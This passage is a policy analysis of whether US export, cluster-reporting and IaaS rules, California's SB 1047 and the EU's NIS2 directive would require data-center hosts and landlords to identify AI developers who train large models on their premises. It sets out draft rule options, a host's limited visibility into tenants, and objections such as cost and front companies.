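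Those provisions applied to a "person that operates a computing cluster". The speed threshold was again 10^20 operations per second, and the cluster's network had to be faster than 100 gigabits per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which initially meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator had to collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to check again before each use by a repeat customer. It also had to keep the IP addresses and times of access, retain its records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

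These duties went well beyond the federal customer-identification proposal by covering American customers as well as foreign ones. Microsoft, for example, would have had to collect OpenAI's details if OpenAI used a large enough cluster.

The word "operates" in SB 1047 would have settled some questions that ownership leaves open. A specialist that ran accelerators for the developer that owned them would probably have counted as an operator with a customer, but it has only a 25 to 50 percent chance of being a provider under the IaaS definition. A finance company that leased out chips without operating them would have been outside SB 1047.

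All three kinds of data-center host would very probably have fallen outside the duties that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, placed on operators of computing clusters. A landlord operates chillers and transformers, but the tenant operates the cluster. The shutdown duty is an argument for covering landlords, since they can cut the power to a building. But the duty to record IP addresses and times of access only works if the operator can see its customers log in, which a landlord normally can't. If a developer ran its own cluster in the building, the cluster would have had an operator but no customer, so nobody would have had to identify anyone. SB 53, a successor law that Newsom signed in 2025, puts its safety duties on developers and has no similar duties for cluster operators.

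### Two definitions in the EU's NIS2 directive

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for important industries. Unlike the American rules, it defines cloud computing and data centre services separately. A "cloud computing service" lets users administer "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" on demand and gives them broad remote access to it. A "data centre service" covers structures for centrally housing, connecting and operating computer equipment, and the facilities for power distribution and environmental control.

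Colocation fits the second definition almost perfectly because the host provides the building, power and cooling, and it doesn't matter who owns the servers. The directive's introductory text explains that lawmakers wanted to cover data-center services even when they are not provided as cloud services. It excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes.

A turnkey hall also fits the European definition well. A powered shell is a harder case because the tenant installs the cooling, so the landlord doesn't supply "all the facilities" the definition describes and may be offering only a building. A build-to-suit landlord's status likewise depends on whether it supplies and runs the power and cooling or leaves the tenant to finish the structure. The difficult cases under this definition therefore depend on who provides the cooling equipment rather than who provides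 the servers.

NIS2's definition of a cloud service is narrower than the American definition of an IaaS product in that it keeps on-demand service, elasticity and sharing, which the president's order dropped from the NIST definition. The supplier of a dedicated cluster on a five-year contract might therefore argue that it isn't selling a cloud service under NIS2, although it could still be providing a data-center service if it supplied the building too.

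Hosts covered by NIS2 must manage security risks and register with the authorities. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The directive generally applies to medium-sized and large companies. It offers a way to define hosts, but it doesn't require them to identify their tenants to the government or report AI training.

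The table compares how each rule would treat the three kinds of host when the tenant owns and runs the chips, assuming the site is somewhere the rule could apply.

| Rule | Colocation host | Wholesale landlord | Build-to-suit landlord | Company with the main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 export rule | Probably no license, unless it imports or transfers the chips | Probably no license | Probably no license | Company that exports the chips or changes their use |
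| September 2024 cluster proposal | Very probably no report | No report | No report, unless it assembles the cluster | Developer, or company that acquires the cluster |
| SB 1047 | Very probably no duty | Very probably no duty | Very probably no duty | Cluster operator, if it has a customer |
| NIS2 | Covered | Covered for a turnkey hall, doubtful for a powered shell | Covered if it supplies power and cooling | The host itself |

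## Extending customer-identification duties to data-center hosts

A landlord that leases a data center to a foreign AI developer knows the tenant's name, but US rules rarely require it to check who owns or controls the tenant or to report that information to the government. Officials could interpret the existing definition of an infrastructure as a service (IaaS) product more broadly, create a new category for hosts, or require whoever operates the servers to identify customers. Which of these would work depends on what a host can find out and how far the Commerce Department's authority extends.

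### Two proposals for compute providers

Three months before Commerce published its 2024 proposal, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended identity checks for any customer, American or foreign, that buys enough computing to train a frontier model. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. The provider would check the customer's incorporation papers, directors and owners, ask what the computing is for, and track the chip-hours billed, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expected most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold, so few would need checking.

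Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity "providing access to computing power and infrastructure". They mainly mean cloud companies, but they also allow for hardware suppliers and large companies that use their own chips. The definition doesn't mention colocation. A host supplies infrastructure without computing power, so the word "and" probably excludes it. A company that leases out chips would more plausibly count as a hardware supplier than a host would.

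Their main argument for regulating the cloud also applies only weakly to hosts. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a government can do neither with chips it has let a company export. A host can cut the power, but the tenant still owns the chips and can take them elsewhere.

In their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI, including to their own staff. Under this definition, a company could not escape the scheme by calling its use internal, which settles the corporate-group question that Commerce left open. They describe the provider as combining chips with power, land and cooling, so they don't say what happens when two companies divide these. Their definition seems most naturally read as making a developer with its own chips in a leased hall its own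 compute provider.

That reading covers the developer but removes the independent check. Heim and colleagues see this as a general weakness of in-house computing and suggest addressing it with whistleblower schemes or direct inspections. A landlord could be another source of information because it is a separate company with its own records, though these are much less detailed than a cloud provider's.

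### What a host can observe

Booth (2024), a real-estate lawyer who has worked on data-center deals for almost three decades, explains that a tenant is normally responsible for almost everything beyond an agreed point in the building. In colocation, the host may help install or repair a customer's machines, but without getting access to the customer's data.

| Fact | Bare cage | Turnkey hall | Powered shell |
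|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's legal identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant's owners, and the people who will use the machines | Only by asking | Only by asking | Only by asking |
| Contracted power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power drawn over time | Yes | Yes | Usually only the total, and not always that |
| Power per rack | Yes | Yes, because the cooling depends on it | Only if the tenant shares its plans |
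| Deliveries of equipment | Usually | Often | Seldom |
| Software, operations performed, model | No | No | No |

Power per rack is the best physical clue to what the tenant has installed. A rack of 72 GB200 chips needs liquid cooling and draws about 150 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 10 for a rack of ordinary servers. A host that supplies the cooling therefore can't easily mistake a training cluster for a bank's back-office servers, but the landlord of a powered shell could, at least in principle, because the tenant installs the cooling.

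A host can also use power to roughly estimate the most computing a tenant could do. If the computers in a hall draw 27 megawatts, they could be about 18,600 H100s, which would perform around 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. They could also be about 12,900 GB200s, which would perform around 10^26. A host that doesn't know the type of chip can't tell whether its tenant could reach a threshold of 10^26 operations.

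Determining what the computing is for is even harder. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software identified types of computing job with around 95 percent accuracy, in some cases from power draw alone. But the experiments mostly used standard jobs on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5 percent error rate could produce too many false reports. A landlord's meter also measures the combined power draw of every machine in the hall, so the power used by one large training run could be mixed with that of many small jobs.

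Landlords also cannot always inspect a tenant's space. According to Booth, tenants with very sensitive data may exclude anyone they have not approved, even in an emergency. The most restrictive leases let the landlord into parts of the tenant's space only in specified kinds of emergency. A rule that required hosts to count chips would conflict with those leases, and the government would have to override the terms or wait for new contracts.

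### Duties a host could carry out

A host could meet most of the customer-identification requirements in the 2024 proposal. It could verify the tenant's identity, trace the tenant's owners, keep records, and report the address and contracted power of a large site. It could also require the tenant to declare in writing which accelerators it will install, who will run them, and whether it will rent them out. The host couldn't confirm all of this, but a false declaration would expose the tenant to penalties and give the host grounds to end the contract.

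A host could also act on a government order, though the type of contract matters. Booth explains that colocation customers usually get a license to use the space, much as a hotel guest does, and that an owner can end a license after a default much more easily than a lease. A landlord with a 15-year lease and lenders who depend on the rent would want a clear legal order before shutting off a tenant's power.

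Training reports are a poor fit for hosts, because a host doesn't know when a run starts, how many operations it takes or how the developer protects the weights. It could only pass on what the tenant told it. A more sensible rule would require the host to give a short notice when a tenant contracts for a large amount of power for accelerators, and another when the tenant changes or the space is sublet.

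Identifying a tenant's users is practical for a data-center host only in a limited sense. Under the 2024 proposal, an American GPU cloud would already have to verify its own customers' identities. A foreign cloud renting out accelerators from leased space in an American data center might not, but its host could require those checks by contract, as the proposal would have American providers do with foreign resellers.

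### Four ways to draft the rule

Commerce could keep the definition and issue guidance that interprets "other fundamental computing resources" broadly, so that a company is an IaaS provider if it supplies anything a customer's computers need to run. This would cover every host, but also the electric utility and the company that laid the fiber. It would also contradict Commerce's reason for excluding domain name registration.

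The law firm Steptoe warned in 2021 that the order's definition "could sweep in other information technology service providers". That description might fit a colocation company that manages its customers' servers, but it hardly fits the landlord of a powered shell. If Commerce read the definition to cover such landlords, there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that courts would uphold that reading. Guidance would be more useful for close cases, such as a host that runs the operating system on a customer's machines, or a chip lessor and a hired operator that sell their services as a package.

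Under a category for hosting accelerators, a company would be a covered host if it supplies the space and power for a customer's accelerators and they can draw more than 5 megawatts. Requiring both space and power excludes the utility, which supplies only power. The 5-megawatt threshold is only an illustration, but it would exempt nearly every ordinary colocation cage. A tenant just below it could run about 2,400 GB200s and would need about 16 months to reach 10^26 operations, or seven weeks to reach 10^25.

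A power threshold suits hosts because their contracts already specify power capacity. European energy rules use one too. As Heim and colleagues note, they require owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance. However, each generation of chips does more work per watt, so larger training runs would fall below a fixed threshold every year, and the government would have to keep lowering it.

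The duty could fall on the operator, meaning whoever decides which users and jobs can run on a cluster. Operators of clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second (about 10,000 H100s) would have to identify themselves and those users, regardless of who owns the machines. Unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, this version would apply even when the operator has no outside customer. It would put the duty on the company with the best information, but a developer that runs its own cluster would be reporting on itself.

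An identification-only rule would require a company that houses another company's computers to verify who the tenant is, who owns the tenant, and who will run the machines. The host would not have to report training or monitor use. Without a minimum size, the rule would cover hosting a dentist's single server as well as leasing a gigawatt campus, and Equinix alone has more than 10,500 customers.

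| Draft | Bare cage | Powered shell | Chip lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad guidance | Host covered | Landlord covered | Lessor covered |
| Hosting category | Host covered only above 5 MW | Landlord covered above 5 MW | Lessor not covered |
| Operator duty | Tenant covered if the cluster is large enough | Tenant covered if the cluster is large enough | Lessee covered if the cluster is large enough |
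| Identification only | Host covered | Landlord covered | Lessor not covered |

The best rule would combine the last three options by requiring the operator to report the cluster and hosts above the power threshold to identify their tenants. Suppose a French laboratory's Delaware subsidiary told the government that it was running 2,000 GB200s in Texas, while its landlord reported a 27-megawatt lease. Officials would know at once from the two reports together, but not from either alone, that one of the figures needed explaining.

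A chain of leases can have more than one landlord. At Lake Mariner, both the project company and Fluidstack supply space and power as landlords. The simplest solution is for each landlord to identify its own tenant, and for only the last landlord in the chain to ask about the chips. A company that leases out chips would still have no duty to identify its customer, but Heim and colleagues mention a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would record that company's purchase and could also record the lease.

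### The limits of Commerce's authority

Executive Order 13984 directs Commerce to write identity-checking rules for American IaaS providers and defines what those providers sell. Commerce can interpret unclear words in that definition, but it can't use this order to regulate companies that the definition leaves out. Egan and Heim reached a similar conclusion about hardware suppliers and in-house computing, for which they thought the president would probably have to issue a new order.

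A new order would be fairly easy to write because the president can amend the definition without Congress. Commerce would therefore gain little by stretching the old wording and defending it in court. A new order would also be the natural place to restore the authority for training reports, which lapsed when Biden's AI order was revoked.

The underlying statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is much broader than the order and is not specific to cloud computing. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property if a foreign country or foreign citizen has "any interest" in it and the person or property is subject to American jurisdiction (Justia). A foreign laboratory's accelerators in Texas and its lease there both qualify. The president can also require "any person", including a landlord, "to keep a full record" of these transactions and to report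 on them before, during or after they take place (govinfo).

The statute gives the president a good basis for making hosts identify foreign tenants, but not for creating a general register of AI training, because the power to regulate depends on a foreign interest. A host could still be required to ask every large tenant where it comes from, since it can't otherwise find the foreign ones. Read literally, "any interest" might cover an American company with a single foreign shareholder, so a sensible order would set an ownership threshold.

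The president must also declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country, under Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense). The emergency behind the 2021 order concerns malicious cyber activity, so it could support checks on foreign clusters that might train models for hacking. Concern about biological weapons would probably need a separate declaration.

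Heim and colleagues note that critics could see permanent reliance on a state of emergency as overreach. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act, which supported the 2024 cluster proposal, can sustain continuous reporting and verification, and they favor new legislation. Legislation is the slowest of these routes, but it is the only one that could securely cover American tenants as well as foreign ones, including both OpenAI's campus in Ohio and a French laboratory's hall in Texas.

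### Objections

The cost to small hosts is a serious objection to a rule without a threshold. The Department of Commerce estimates that a company would spend $9,440 developing an identification program, then between about $6,600 and $43,000 a year updating and certifying it, plus $39 for each new account. Commerce refused to exempt small IaaS providers because an attacker can use any of them. That reason doesn't apply to frontier training, because a small host can't supply enough power for it.

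For leases above 5 megawatts, the cost of identifying customers is small relative to the rent. At the rent for SB Energy's Austin hall, a 5-megawatt lease would bring in about $16 million a year, and Commerce's highest estimate of the annual cost is about 0.3 percent of that. Industry groups thought Commerce's estimates were far too low, but even ten times the highest one would be about 3 percent of the rent.

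A better objection is that the government would learn little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) argued that identity checks have limited value because foreign attackers can use American "strawman" customers or invent an American identity. A landlord's credit checks would probably expose an invented identity, but not a real Delaware company with hidden foreign backers. Asking where the rent comes from would help, but a foreign government could probably afford to set up a convincing front company.

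A developer could also divide its chips among several hosts. To get 27 megawatts while staying below 5 megawatts at each site, it would need six sites, linked well enough to train one model. Bank customers similarly split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and the United States eventually made that a crime. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, according to Egan and Heim, so a duty on hosts would also need enforcement.

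Even if tenants are honest, the host's report would contain only a name, a location and an amount of power. For the largest campuses, much of that is already in permits and securities filings. The reports would be most useful for identifying foreign tenants that have avoided publicity, but there is no public example of such a tenant training a frontier model in a host's data center. This limited benefit justifies a brief notice from a few dozen landlords much better than a large new compliance system.

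Privacy is less of a problem for hosts than for cloud companies because hosts hold no customer data. The risk depends on how much information the rule requires. Contracted power reveals little, but a minute-by-minute record of power use could show a competitor when a laboratory had started a major training run. Egan and Heim's list of details also includes the home addresses and birth dates of beneficial owners, which a landlord would have to store securely. A requirement to name every user would be much worse, since a hospital's servers may have thousands of users.

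Finally, developers might build elsewhere. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers could move to countries with lighter rules, and they recommend an international body modeled on the one that coordinates action against money laundering. A tenant can choose Norway over Texas before it signs a lease. For most tenants, though, a few hours of paperwork will matter far less than how soon they can get power. The tenants most likely to leave over an identity check are the ones the government most wants to identify. Once they are abroad, the government would have to rely on export controls, which don't restrict developers from most countries.
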